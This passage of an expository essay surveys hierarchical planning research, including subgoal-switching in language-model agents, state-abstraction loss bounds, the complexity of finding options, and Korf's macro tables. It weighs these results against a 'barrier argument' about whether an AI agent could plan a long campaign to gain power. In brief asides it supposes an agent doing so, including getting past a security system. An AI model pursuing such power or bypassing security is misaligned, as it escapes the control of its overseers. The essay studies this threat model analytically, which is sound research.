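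The environments also favoured the method, because Kobayashi and colleagues built every task from a few reusable subgoals. The agents in the recordings could already reach these subgoals, and the ant had learned to do so with an extra signal that showed it which way to go. The metacontroller therefore recovered abstract steps already present in the behaviour it observed. This result is still relevant to the barrier argument, because a system that learns to imitate people might pick up their subgoals in the same way. Kobayashi and colleagues did not test this in large language models.

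### Language-model agents that switch too early or too late

Some language-model agents write their subgoals in words. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Stable Temporal Abstraction for Language Model Agents* (Mohajer Hamidi, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studies one such method, called HiPER. On each turn, the agent decides whether to keep its current subgoal or switch to a new one, then acts. A subgoal such as "heat the object" should last several turns, since the agent has to go to an appliance, open it, put the object in and turn it on.

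HiPER's agents often gave up their subgoals much sooner. The researchers trained a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, and on WebShop, a simulated online shop. By the end of training, the agent replaced a subgoal after only one turn on 55% of turns in ALFWorld and 60% in WebShop. On another 15% and 11% of turns, respectively, it kept a subgoal that had already lasted at least eight turns, which the researchers counted as too long. These two behaviors are milder versions of the two forms of collapse in option-critic.

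Their remedy, STAC, adds a small penalty to the training signal for the keep-or-switch decision in both of these cases. It leaves the reward unchanged, along with the training signals for subgoals and actions. Early replacements fell to 7% of turns in ALFWorld and 15% in WebShop, and late ones to 10% and 4%. The average subgoal in ALFWorld lasted 4.0 turns instead of 1.7. The agents also completed more tasks, as these success rates show:

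| Model and benchmark | Best method without subgoals | HiPER | HiPER with STAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, ALFWorld | 59.1% | 83.3% | 91.4% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, WebShop | 51.3% | 61.4% | 69.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, ALFWorld | 12.5% | 28.6% | 52.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, WebShop | 1.6% | 1.8% | 17.6% |

The improvement was especially large on ALFWorld tasks that involve moving two objects, where the agent has to finish with the first before starting on the second. Success on these tasks rose from 23% to 81% with Qwen3-0.6B, although HiPER's results varied greatly between training runs.

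Most of the benefit seems to come from preventing early switches. On ALFWorld, penalising only early switches gave a success rate of 89.2%, compared with 84.1% for penalising only late ones. But each figure is an average of three training runs, too few to separate the two effects with confidence. Stronger penalties reduced both kinds of mistake further, yet success fell to 87.5% when the penalty was four times as large, presumably because an agent is sometimes right to switch after one turn.

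An agent can achieve such success rates without a working hierarchy, as one HiPER run shows. By the end of training, less than 2% of the agent's output followed the required format, so its keep-or-switch decisions were mostly unreadable. It still completed 81% of the ALFWorld tasks, about as many as the average HiPER agent.

The models were also small, and the gain on ALFWorld was only about four points with the larger model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. STAC's only test of a subgoal is its age, although some subgoals are out of date after two turns and others are worth keeping for twenty. Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues based the eight-turn limit on attempts of at most 50 turns, with about five subgoals in each. An agent working on a plan that takes months would need some other way to tell when a subgoal was out of date.

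## How much is lost by ignoring detail

An agent that plans in large steps still has to keep track of its situation, but it cannot consider every detailed state separately, and the details it ignores may matter. The hiker who thinks of herself only as "west of the river" might be above or below a waterfall. Researchers in reinforcement learning have calculated how much reward an agent can lose by ignoring such differences.

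A state abstraction is a function, $\phi$ (phi), that maps each detailed state to one abstract state. The usual way to model the abstract states is to average the rewards and transition probabilities of the detailed states that map to each one. The agent finds the best policy for this abstract model and follows it in the real environment, taking the same action in all detailed states that share an abstract state.

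### Which states an agent can safely merge

*Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) defines five kinds of exact abstraction, which differ in what the merged states must have in common. Four of them refer to action values. The optimal action value, $Q^*(s,a)$, is the discounted reward an agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts optimally from then on.

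*Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, by the same researchers (Walsh, Li and Littman), summarises what each kind of abstraction preserves. The table covers Q-learning, a standard method that estimates action values from experience, and planning with the abstract model. It lists the kinds from strictest to loosest.

| What merged states share | Policy found by planning | Policy found by Q-learning |
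|---|---|---|
| Rewards and chances of reaching each abstract state | Optimal | Optimal |
| Action values under every policy | Optimal | Optimal |
| Optimal action values | Optimal | Optimal |
| The best action and its value | Optimal | Optimal, but the estimates may never settle |
| The best action only | Sometimes worse | Sometimes worse |

A looser rule for merging states lets the agent ignore more. In an example from Walsh and colleagues, an agent moves around a grid that also has a colour and a counter, each with $d$ possible values. The agent can raise either at any time, but doing so never helps. The penalty for raising the counter is always the same, so an agent that merges states by their optimal action values can ignore the counter. It has to keep track of the colour, because the penalty for raising the colour depends on its current value. An agent that merges states by the best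 action and its value can ignore both. With $d = 100$, the first rule reduces the 10,000 combinations of colour and counter to 100, and the second reduces them to 1.

Merging states by their best action alone would also let the agent ignore its vertical position on the grid, but planning with the merged states would give it a worse policy. States with the same best action can differ in value, and the agent needs those values to decide which group to head for. Suppose the founder could enter either of two markets, and the best action in both is to launch at once, which earns 10 in one market and 1 in the other. If she treats the markets as a single state, her model values both at the average, 5.5. She might then turn down a sure 4 elsewhere to enter the market where she earns 1.

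### A bound for states that are nearly alike

In a realistic environment, hardly any two states are exactly alike, so exact abstraction may merge nothing. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, let the agent merge states whose optimal action values differ by at most $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) for every action. They proved that the resulting policy loses at most

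$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

compared with the optimal policy, whatever state the agent starts in. The effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, enters twice because errors build up once in the model's values and again in the agent's choices.

The proof first bounds the error in the values. Averaging over a group can shift an action's value by up to $\varepsilon$. Each action's value also depends on the values of later states, which the averaging shifts too. With discounting, these errors add up to at most $\varepsilon + \gamma\varepsilon + \gamma^2\varepsilon + \dots = \varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$.

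Suppose the agent chooses an action by comparing these values. It may overrate a bad action by $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ and underrate the best one by the same amount, so it can lose $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ in a single choice. It may make a mistake of this size at every later step too, in which case the discounted sum of the losses is $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$.

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can earn more than $1/(1-\gamma)$ in total. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the numbers are as follows:

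| | $\gamma = 0.9$ | $\gamma = 0.99$ |
|---|---|---|
| Most reward any policy can earn | 10 | 100 |
| Largest error in an action's value | 0.1 | 1 |
| Largest cost of one choice | 0.2 | 2 |
| Bound on the total loss | 2 | 200 |

At $\gamma = 0.9$, the agent loses at most 2 out of a possible 10. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound is 200 out of a possible 100, which is uninformative because no agent can lose more than the 100 it could earn.

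The bound becomes empty once $\varepsilon$ reaches $(1-\gamma)/2$, which is 0.005 at $\gamma = 0.99$. To keep the guarantee from $\gamma = 0.9$, that the agent loses no more than a fifth of the maximum, $\varepsilon$ would have to be 0.001. Action values range up to 100 at $\gamma = 0.99$ instead of 10, so the merged states must match to within 0.001% of the range rather than 0.1%. In general, a horizon ten times as long requires a match a hundred times as close, relative to that range.

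To check whether two states have similar action values, an agent must know those values, and it usually doesn't until it has solved the problem. It might be easier to check whether the states have similar rewards and transitions. Abel and colleagues also proved a bound for this case, but it grows with the cube of the horizon and with the number of detailed states. With 100 states and $\gamma = 0.9$, the bound is no smaller than the largest possible loss unless the rewards and transition probabilities match to within about 0.00006. The bound is this loose partly because the proof converts differences in rewards and transitions into differences in action values and then applies the earlier bound.

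### What an empty bound means

An empty bound guarantees nothing, but it does not show that long plans fail. An agent loses as much as the bound allows only if its value estimates are wrong by the largest possible amount, in the direction that misleads it, at every step. An agent whose estimates are slightly wrong will often still choose the best action. In the example with $\gamma = 0.99$, no estimate is off by more than 1. If the best action in every state beats the others by more than 2, the agent always picks it and loses nothing, although the bound is 200.

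Abel and colleagues measured the actual losses in five small problems with $\gamma = 0.95$, where the bound is vacuous once $\varepsilon$ reaches 0.025. One was a grid ten cells high and four wide, with a reward for reaching the top. Every cell in a row has the same action values, so merging each row reduced 40 states to ten without losing any reward. The grid could be a million cells wide and still need only ten abstract states. In two other problems, a chain of ten states and a grid with mines, the agent kept all or nearly all of its reward as $\varepsilon$ rose and the number of abstract states fell.

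In the fourth problem, a taxi had to pick up a passenger and drop them off. The agent lost nothing until $\varepsilon$ reached roughly 0.025, and then its reward dropped sharply. Abel and colleagues explain that the agent earns a reward only if it completes the journey, so it earns nothing once the abstraction merges states that the agent must tell apart to do this. In the last problem, which had 100 randomly connected states and many policies that were nearly as good as the best, the reward declined gradually.

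A plan to gain power may be more like the taxi problem than the random one. If the founder treats all investors as alike and one of them has the right to replace her, she may lose the company rather than a small share of its profits. If many different routes would serve her purpose, she can miss some of these details and still succeed.

The agent's loss also depends on where the abstraction is inaccurate. *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a bound that weights errors by how often the agent visits each state, under both the optimal policy and the policy it got from the abstract model. Errors in states that neither policy visits add nothing to the bound, so the hiker can have a very vague idea of the mountains to the north if no sensible route goes there.

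Better proofs cannot remove all of the pessimism, however. For tasks of fixed length, *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) bounds how much reward an agent can lose in one attempt when it treats each group of states as a single state. The bound is tight up to a constant factor, so in the worst problems an agent does lose about that much. A better guarantee requires knowing something about the problem, such as which states the agent will visit.

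All of these losses are relative to the optimal policy, which a limited planner could not have found. Ho and colleagues imagine a camper who has to get to a bridge every morning. She could learn every tree and shortcut, or walk to the river and follow it to the bridge. Following the river takes longer each day but is much quicker to learn, so it may be the better choice on a short trip. Similarly, a planner that loses 2 out of 10 by ignoring detail still does well if the alternative is a search it cannot finish.

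### Merging states and actions together

In the abstractions described so far, the agent still chooses one primitive action at a time. *Value Iteration with Options and State Aggregation* (2015) reports experiments in which merging states and using options helped only when combined. In *Value Preserving State-Action Abstractions* (2020), Abel, Umbanhowar and colleagues asked which combinations let an agent behave almost optimally.

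They required that each option can start anywhere in one abstract state and stops as soon as the agent leaves it. If each of the four rooms in Sutton and colleagues' grid is an abstract state, an option takes the agent out of its current room. The agent chooses an option based only on which room it is in, but the option's policy can use the agent's exact position. Assigning an option to every room determines the agent's action in every cell, so researchers can compare its policy directly with the optimal one.

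An option is good to within $\varepsilon$ if an agent that follows it out of the abstract state, and acts optimally afterwards, loses at most $\varepsilon$ compared with acting optimally throughout. This has to hold wherever in the abstract state the agent begins. If every abstract state has at least one such option, then some assignment of options loses at most

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

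With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound is 1 out of a possible 100. The horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, appears only once in the bound because the agent loses at most $\varepsilon$ each time it chooses an option, and it may choose a new one at every step. If every option lasts at least 20 steps, the bound falls to $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma^{20})$, or about 0.055. Long options therefore reduce both the possible loss and the amount of search, provided they are good.

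Abel, Umbanhowar and colleagues proved similar results for three other conditions, such as having an option in each abstract state that ends in similar places to the optimal one, after similar times and with similar rewards. The bounds for these conditions contain the square of the horizon. They also proved a converse, that if a set of options allows a policy that loses at most some amount, then every detailed state must have at least one available option that is within that amount of optimal.

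The $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ bound has no term for the quality of the state abstraction, as Abel (2020) points out in a blog post on the paper. The abstraction's quality still matters indirectly, because a single option has to work well from every position in the group, and such an option is harder to find when the group is larger and more varied.

In a test on the four rooms, the researchers calculated good options in advance and gave them to an agent that learned by trial and error. With one good option per room, it found a nearly optimal policy from very little experience. With randomly chosen options, it failed even after a million samples. Even when every set contained a good option, the agent found worse policies from the same amount of experience as the number of options per room rose towards five, because it had more choices to explore.

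The result extends to hierarchies with many levels, where the loss grows at most in proportion to the number of levels if two assumptions hold. Adjacent levels must assign similar values to the same policy, and each level must be able to express a policy nearly as good as the best one at the level below. When each abstract step breaks down into three, a plan of 27 actions needs three levels and a plan of 729 needs six. If the loss per level stays the same, a plan 27 times as long has twice the loss. Abel, Umbanhowar and colleagues strongly suspect that well-chosen abstractions can meet both assumptions, but they did not prove it.

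### Finding the good policy

The 2020 bounds guarantee that a good assignment of options exists, but an agent planning with an abstract model may not find it. For example, the founder who treated two markets as one could have taken the sure 4, but she chose a different option based on her model. *Realizable Abstractions* (Cipollone, Iocchi and Leonetti, 2025) gives conditions under which the best plan in the abstract model is also nearly optimal in the real environment.

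They require that the agent can reproduce whatever the model predicts. If the model includes a move from one abstract state to another, then wherever the agent enters the first state, it must have an option that makes the move with about the predicted probability, speed and reward along the way. The model must also be optimistic, meaning it never underestimates what an option can achieve. Otherwise a model that predicted nothing good would pass the test.

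Suppose the model gets the rewards right and overstates the discounted chance of any move by at most $\delta$ (delta). With $N$ abstract states, their bound on the loss then becomes

$$\frac{\delta N}{(1-\gamma)(1-\bar\gamma)},$$

where $\bar\gamma$ is the discount factor of the abstract model. The number of detailed states does not appear, so there can be infinitely many. But the predictions must still be accurate. With ten abstract states, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\bar\gamma = 0.9$, an error of 0.001 allows a loss of 10 out of 100.

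Some groupings cannot meet the conditions. In one example, an agent can enter a region of a grid at two points, one 11 steps from the exit and the other 21. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the discounted chances of reaching the exit are 0.57 and 0.34. If the model predicts 0.6, its prediction is nearly right for the first entrance but far too high for the second. Konidaris warned about groupings like this one.

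Cipollone and colleagues also worked out when an abstract model can have a shorter horizon than the real problem. This requires that moves between abstract states take many steps and that rewards be rare. If any option can leave its abstract state in a single step, or if the agent can collect the full reward at every step, the horizon does not shrink.

A long plan to gain power could meet both requirements, since each stage might last for months and most of the benefit would come at the end. Making the stages predictable from every starting point would be harder. "Has raised money" could describe a founder with two years of funding or one with two months. Cipollone and colleagues let the model's predictions depend on the previous abstract state as well as the current one, so the founder could plan differently after a bank loan than after selling shares. If two share sales can leave her in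 very different positions, she needs a finer set of abstract states.

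## What it costs to find a good abstraction

Most of the savings described so far depend on abstractions that somebody had already found. Sutton and colleagues supplied the doorway options, and experts wrote SHOP's methods. Several theorems support the sceptical view that hierarchy only moves the difficulty of long-term planning from finding a plan to finding an abstraction. The founder can search a million combinations of six abstract steps, but first she needs to know which steps to consider.

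### Checking an abstraction

Zilles and Holte worked out how hard it is to avoid spurious states, the impossible situations that can appear when a planner ignores detail. They considered abstractions that drop some of the variables that describe a state, and abstractions that treat some values of a variable as the same. They assumed that the planner has a compact description of the problem in terms of variables and actions, rather than a list of every state.

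Under that assumption, checking whether an abstraction is free of spurious states is PSPACE-complete, so it is as hard as planning. The proof turns any planning problem into a question about an abstraction. Suppose the problem is whether an agent can get from state A to state B. Zilles and Holte add what amounts to a switch, and the original actions work only when it is on. When the switch is off and the agent is in A, it has two new actions. Both turn the switch on, but one leaves the agent in A and the other takes it to B.

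If the planner ignores the switch, the agent always appears able to go straight from A to B. This does no harm if the agent could get from A to B anyway. If it could not, the simplified problem wrongly shows B as reachable for an agent that starts in A with the switch on. Checking the abstraction therefore requires finding out whether the agent can reach B, so a fast way to check abstractions would also be a fast way to solve planning problems.

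It is also PSPACE-complete to decide whether a problem has any useful abstraction of this kind that drops variables. Both questions can be answered in polynomial time if the number of variables is fixed. For abstractions that merge values, deciding whether one exists is NP-complete even with three variables and a full list of states. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in the class, and most computer scientists believe that no polynomial-time method exists for them.

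Good abstractions are much easier to find for some familiar puzzles. In Rubik's Cube, a planner can ignore all the corner pieces, because they don't affect where a turn sends the edge pieces. In a sliding-tile puzzle, it can treat several numbered tiles as identical if it keeps track of the blank space. In general, an abstraction has no spurious states if it keeps everything that determines whether an action is possible, and a planner can often check this by reading the list of actions.

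Whether a problem passes this test also depends on how it is described. The Blocks World fails in its usual form, but it passes if the description lists the height of each stack and the blocks in it from the bottom up. A move then depends only on the heights, so the planner can safely ignore which block is which. However, Zilles and Holte think that finding such a description is, in general, at least as hard as finding a good abstraction for the original description.

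### Choosing the best options

In *Finding Options that Minimize Planning Time* (2018), Jinnai, Abel and colleagues studied a planner that updates the value of every state in repeated sweeps, as in the four rooms. They wanted to find the smallest set of options that lets it finish within a given number of sweeps, or the $k$ options that let it finish in the fewest sweeps. They allowed only options with a single start state and a single end state, and they did not count the computation needed to predict what each option does.

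Both problems are NP-hard, or at least as hard as the NP-complete ones, even if nothing happens by chance. They resemble placing as few fire stations as possible so that every house is within ten minutes of one. An option that leads to the goal helps the states near its starting point, and together the chosen options must help every state that would otherwise take too long.

A planner might settle for a set of options that is nearly the best. If outcomes are deterministic, a polynomial-time algorithm can find a set at most about $\log n$ times as large as the smallest, where $n$ is the number of states. No polynomial-time algorithm can do substantially better unless P = NP. If outcomes are random, Jinnai and colleagues proved that, under a similar assumption, no fast algorithm can guarantee a set much better than the trivial one, which includes every candidate option. Choosing the best $k$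 options is easier to approximate. In the deterministic case, their algorithm comes within a factor of the optimum that is almost constant as $k$ grows.

For a single problem, finding the options that best speed up planning may take longer than planning without them, because a planner can solve a Markov decision process in time polynomial in the number of states. Even the approximation algorithms take more computation than solving the problem without options. Jinnai and colleagues recommend these algorithms for evaluating methods that need less computation, rather than for planning.

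One experiment in a four-room grid compared the best possible options with options that start at bottlenecks, the states that lie on the largest number of shortest paths between other states. The bottlenecks were close to the best starting points, and planning with them was nearly as fast as with the best options. Trying every set of options to find the best one was feasible within ten minutes only for sets of up to four. This shows that good options can be easy to find even when the best ones are not, although the four-room grid is an unusually favourable case because its doorways are obvious bottlenecks.

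### Long plans with no short description

A hierarchy can also describe a long plan briefly. Moving 40 disks in the Tower of Hanoi takes over a trillion moves, but the recipe is short: move the smaller disks out of the way, move the biggest, then put the smaller ones back on top, using the same recipe for each smaller stack. *Limits for Compact Representations of Plans* (Bäckström and Jonsson, 2011) examines whether every long plan has such a recipe.

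They studied propositional planning, where the shortest plan can be exponentially longer than the problem's description. A recipe is compact if its length grows only polynomially with the length of that description. The recipe must also be usable, meaning the agent can quickly read off the actions in order or look up any one of them, such as the millionth.

If a single algorithm could provide this kind of access to a plan for every solvable problem, P would equal NP. Bäckström and Jonsson proved this by building planning problems around logical formulas. In each problem, the first action of any plan shows whether some choice of true and false values makes the formula true. An algorithm with quick access to that action could therefore solve an NP-complete problem quickly.

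Some problems probably have no usable recipe at all if the agent must be able to look up any action. Bäckström and Jonsson showed that if every problem had such a recipe, even one that no algorithm could find, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse. This hierarchy is a ladder of complexity classes above NP that most computer scientists believe are all different. It is an open question whether every problem has a usable recipe that only gives the actions in order. But if every problem had one that could also be checked quickly, NP would equal PSPACE.

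Bäckström and Jonsson (2014), in *Algorithms and Limits for Compact Plan Representations*, describe some exceptions. For a restricted family of problems called 3S, a planner can write a compact recipe in polynomial time even when the plan is exponentially long. If the agent can undo every action, there is always a recipe that delivers actions promptly, but only because the procedure keeps doing and undoing a pointless action while it works out the next useful one.

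These limits have little direct bearing on a plan to gain power, because a plan an agent can carry out within a few years is short enough to write down in full. But they suggest that no single style of hierarchy will suit every problem.

### Paying once and using the abstraction many times

The theorems rule out fast methods that find the best abstraction, or one close to it, for every problem of a given kind. A limited planner needs only a good enough abstraction for the problems it meets. It can also reuse that abstraction, which spreads the work of finding it over many problems. This is called amortisation.

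Let $C_{\text{flat}}$ be the computation needed to solve one problem without the abstraction, and $C_{\text{hier}}$ the computation needed with it. If finding the abstraction costs $C_{\text{learn}}$, an agent that solves $N$ problems saves computation overall when $C_{\text{learn}} + N C_{\text{hier}}$ is less than $N C_{\text{flat}}$, which means

$$N > \frac{C_{\text{learn}}}{C_{\text{flat}} - C_{\text{hier}}}.$$

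Suppose an abstraction takes $10^9$ units of computation to find and reduces the computation needed for each problem from $10^6$ units to $10^3$. The agent breaks even after about 1,001 problems. After 10,000, it has used about 1 billion units, compared with 10 billion without the abstraction.

This assumes that the abstraction helps every time. Suppose it works on only one problem in ten, and on the others the agent uses $10^3$ units to discover that it doesn't fit, then searches in the ordinary way. The agent then has to solve about 10,100 problems before the abstraction saves as many units as it took to find. If the abstraction works on fewer than one problem in a thousand, it never saves that many.

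The problems must therefore share some structure, and the agent must find abstractions that capture it. According to Konidaris's *On the necessity of abstraction*, options learned for a single task have to save more effort than it took to learn them before that task is over, while learning options for later tasks requires the agent to predict from limited data which ones will be useful. *Toward Discovering Options that Achieve Faster Planning* (2022) reports that sets of options that scored better on training tasks, by a measure that rewards good solutions with few options, also reduced the computation needed to plan on new tasks. But the new tasks were similar to the old ones, and *Discovery of Options via Meta-Learned Subgoals* (2021) notes that options unsuited to a new task can make exploration harder and hurt performance.

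In some environments, $C_{\text{hier}}$ also stays high however large $C_{\text{learn}}$ is. Suppose an agent can study the available actions for as long as it likes before it learns its starting state and goal, but can keep only a summary of polynomial size. Bäckström and Jonsson (2011) proved that, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, this preparation does not in general put the later problem of deciding whether a plan exists in NP.

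For very long plans, the number of problems an abstraction is used on matters less. If a flat search would take $10^{27}$ units, as in the plan of 27 actions, an abstraction that takes $10^9$ units to find saves work the first time it is used. The agent only needs to be capable of the $10^9$ units of work, and it may get there by learning on small problems first, as Xu and Muñoz-Avila's planner did. An agent might carry out a plan to gain great power only once, but many of the steps, such as raising money or persuading people, come up constantly in ordinary work.

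### Learning skills first and symbols second

Konidaris (2015), in *Constructing Abstraction Hierarchies Using a Skill-Symbol Loop*, starts with an agent's actions and derives the state groupings from them. An agent that groups states first may waste effort on groupings that no workable action fits. The method relies on a 2014 result by Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez that an agent's skills determine the state abstraction it needs for planning.

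A plan made of skills works only if each skill leaves the agent in a state where it can start the next. To check this, the agent needs symbols, which are names for sets of states. For each skill, it needs one symbol for the states where the skill can start, and enough others to work out where the skill may leave it. Konidaris and his co-authors proved that these symbols are necessary and sufficient for deciding whether such a plan will work. A skill that always ends in the same set of states, wherever it began, needs only two symbols, so an agent with ten such skills needs at most twenty, however many cameras and joints it has.

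The agent can then repeat the process. It learns some skills, builds the symbols they require, and learns larger skills in the smaller problem that results. In Konidaris's example, a robot moves an apple between two boxes. It begins with five skills for moving, positioning, closing and opening its gripper. It notices that it always closes the gripper after positioning it around the apple, and combines the two skills into "grab apple". The next round produces a single skill, "swap apple", which needs only the symbols "apple in box 1" and "apple in box 2".

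Each abstract action in this hierarchy is a skill the agent can carry out, so the hierarchy has the downward refinement property. Konidaris tested such a hierarchy on a simulated taxi that collects and delivers a passenger on a five-by-five grid with four depots. The original problem has 650 states. Skills for driving to each depot reduce it to 20, and skills for delivering the passenger to each depot reduce it to 4. The table gives planning times in milliseconds for three tasks.

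| Task | Hierarchy | Skills added, states unchanged | Primitive actions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the passenger to another depot | under 1 | 770 | 1,423 |
| The same, with the taxi ending at a chosen depot | 11 | 1,011 | 1,767 |
| Leave the passenger on an ordinary square | 1,343 | 1,174 | 1,315 |

In the first two tasks, skills alone cut the time by less than half, and most of the saving came from planning with fewer states. The third task had a goal that could not be expressed at the upper levels. The planner searched those levels for a match, found none and went back to primitive actions, which made it about 2% slower than it would have been without a hierarchy.

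Konidaris designed the taxi's skills by hand, so these times don't include the time needed to find them. Once an agent has its skills, the rest of the loop is automatic. But the agent still has to decide which skills to learn, and Jinnai and colleagues' results show how hard it can be to choose the best ones.

### How people choose subgoals

People seem to choose subgoals that make planning easier. Correa, Ho and colleagues (2023) give the example of walking from work to the post office in *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*. You might plan to go via a café you visit every morning, because you already know how to get there and can easily work out the rest of the route. The detour may add a few steps but save some thought.

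Their model scores each possible subgoal by adding the length of the resulting route to the number of steps a search algorithm takes to find that route, then averaging this total over all the trips a person might make in that environment. The best subgoal has the lowest average. Because one subgoal has to serve many trips, the model includes a form of amortisation.

The best subgoal also depends on how the person searches. A halfway point shortens a breadth-first search, but it lengthens a random walk, because the walk might otherwise have reached the goal without passing through that point.

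To test the model, Correa and colleagues drew 30 networks at random from the 11,117 possible connected networks of eight locations. Each participant learned one network by making 60 short trips through it, and could see only the connections from their current location. The researchers then asked participants where they would set a subgoal on ten different trips. Of the 952 people who finished, the researchers analyzed only the 806 whose routes were reasonably efficient.

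The researchers compared their model with two earlier theories, in which people look for clusters of locations or for routes they can reuse. Of these, the version of their model that searches to gradually increasing depths predicted people's choices best, but a simpler rule of choosing the location on the largest number of shortest paths predicted them even better. This is the bottleneck rule that worked well for Jinnai and colleagues. Its choices were usually close to the model's and took far less computation to find, so people may use something like it as a shortcut. They probably don't apply the rule exactly, because that would require finding the shortest path between every pair of locations.

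Most of the evidence comes from what people said about their subgoals. In 75% of trips with several shortest routes, the participant's route passed through the subgoal they later named, compared with 71% expected by chance. The instructions also suggested that subgoals might help. The experiment is therefore better evidence of which subgoals people prefer than of how often they use them without prompting. It also used only eight locations, far fewer than a real plan involves.

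### Who can pay the cost

An agent can get some of its abstractions from evolution or from other agents. A foal can walk within hours of birth, so most of that skill must have evolved. But evolution can only supply abstractions for situations that recurred over many generations. Konidaris points out that nothing like chess appears in our evolutionary history, so people must form its concepts during their lives. They can also learn these concepts from others, because a culture preserves what earlier generations worked out.

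Much of the computation needed to find an abstraction can be done during an AI system's training. Suppose training uses $10^9$ units of computation to find an abstraction, and a million copies of the system each use it on one problem. That is 1,000 units of training per copy. If planning takes another 1,000 units, each copy solves its problem with a total of 2,000 units instead of a million, although no copy would have had enough computation to do the training by itself.

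The barrier argument concerns the limit on how much an agent can compute when it plans, which may be far less than the computation used to train it. Training can supply abstractions in advance, but only those that the training data or tasks make it possible to learn. The agent would have to use computation to find the rest during the task, for example when working out how to get past a security system unlike any it had met.

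## Stored action sequences and growing skill libraries

The simplest way for an agent to reuse its solution to an unfamiliar obstacle is to save the sequence of actions that worked. The planner can then use this stored sequence, called a macro-operator or macro, as if it were one action. Unlike an option, a macro is a fixed list that can't react to what happens while it runs, so it works best where nothing happens by chance.

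### A table that solves Rubik's Cube

Rubik's Cube has about $4 \times 10^{19}$ positions. Korf (1985), in *Macro-Operators*, estimated that a computer making a million twists a second would take 700,000 years, on average, to solve it by blind search. A solver can divide the problem by putting the pieces in place one at a time, but placing a new piece usually means moving some that are already in the right place.

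Rules of thumb don't help either. Korf tested four on a smaller 2×2×2 cube, including the number of pieces in the right place. None gave a useful estimate of how many twists remained, and positions that looked nearly solved were further from the solution than the average position.

Korf's program uses macros that may disturb the pieces already placed but restore them by the end. It keeps the macros in a table with a column for each piece, in the order it places them, and a row for each position and orientation the piece might have. To solve a cube, the program finds the first piece, looks up the macro for its position and orientation, and carries it out. It then does the same for each remaining piece in order, without any search.

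The table has 238 macros of up to 14 twists. Solving a cube with them takes 86 twists on average, compared with 125 for ten people in an informal survey. Korf (1997) gives 50 to 100 twists as typical of such strategies. Tomas Rokicki and colleagues proved in 2010 that 20 twists are always enough, so these solutions are far longer than necessary.

A small table of macros can cover many positions because each macro works wherever the later pieces are. Ten pieces with ten possible positions each could have up to ten billion arrangements, but the table would need only 100 macros.

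To fill the table, the program searches outwards from the solved cube and records which pieces each sequence of twists leaves in place. It saves a lot of work by joining sequences. If two sequences have the same effect on the first five pieces, doing one and then the reverse of the other returns those five to where they started and usually moves some of the others. The program can therefore find a 12-twist macro by searching only six twists deep. It found the last seven macros by combining others from the table, and the whole process took less than 15 minutes on a computer of the time.

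Korf showed that, with enough memory and reversible moves, filling the table takes about as long as solving a single problem by search with the same subgoals. Filling the table therefore saves time overall after only a few problems. He compares the subgoals to stepping stones across a stream, where the difficulty of crossing depends on the widest gap between stones, not the width of the stream.

The method relies on a property he calls operator decomposability. A move's effect on a piece must depend only on where that piece is, or at most on where that piece and those the program has already placed are. The cube has this property. The Eight Puzzle, in which a player slides eight numbered tiles around a three-by-three frame with one empty square, also has it if the program places the empty square first and describes the board by listing where each tile is. If the program instead lists which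 tile is on each square, the moves no longer have the property.

Business and politics rarely have this structure. The effect of a founder's sales pitch depends on what her rivals are doing, and she cannot arrange their actions beforehand.

### Rules learned from getting stuck

Each of Korf's tables works for only one puzzle, whereas Soar, a general problem-solving program from the early 1980s, learns from whatever problem it is working on. *Chunking in Soar* (Laird, Rosenbloom and Newell, 1985) describes how it learns.

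Soar's knowledge consists of rules that propose and rank possible steps. When the rules do not determine what to do next, for example because two moves are tied, Soar reaches an impasse. It makes resolving the impasse a subgoal, which may involve trying each move to see where it leads, and stores the answer as a new rule, called a chunk. The next time the same choice comes up, Soar uses the chunk and avoids the impasse.

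A chunk can also apply in situations Soar has never encountered. *Varieties of Learning in Soar* (Steier, Laird and colleagues, 1987) explains that a chunk's conditions include only the features Soar checked while working on the subgoal. Changes in other features don't affect whether the chunk applies.

Laird and colleagues used chunks in Soar to reproduce Korf's table of 35 macros for the Eight Puzzle. Soar stores a chunk for each choice of move, so even with a rule against undoing the last move, it would have needed 170 chunks if each had served only one purpose. Because many chunks also worked in rotated or mirrored positions, 61 were enough. Soar was too slow to find all the sequences itself, so a person had to guide its search along the right paths.

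A chunk saves more work when the next problem is similar to the one it was learned from. Steier and colleagues describe a version of Soar that worked out how to configure VAX computers. When it repeated a task, its chunks made the solution process between 20 and 200 times shorter, but they had little effect on different tasks. Another version, which designed sorting algorithms, made 90 to 97% fewer decisions when it designed the same algorithm again and up to 20% fewer when it designed a different one. Soar's developers have since added other ways to learn and remember, including reinforcement learning and a memory for past events, according to *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (2022).

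### The price of a larger library

Every macro gives the planner one more choice at each point of its search. Suppose the planner has $b$ primitive actions and stores $m$ macros of length $\ell$. If the macros fit the problem perfectly, a plan of $d$ actions becomes a plan of $d/\ell$ macros, and a blind search covers about $(b+m)^{d/\ell}$ sequences. If no macro fits, the plan still takes $d$ steps, and the search covers about $(b+m)^d$ sequences.

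For example, a planner that chooses among ten actions at each of 12 steps faces $10^{12}$ possible sequences without macros. The table shows the effect of adding 20 macros of four actions each.

| Macros used in the plan | Steps in the plan | Sequences to search |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 27,000 |
| 2 | 6 | 729 million |
| 1 | 9 | 20 trillion |
| 0 | 12 | about $5 \times 10^{17}$ |

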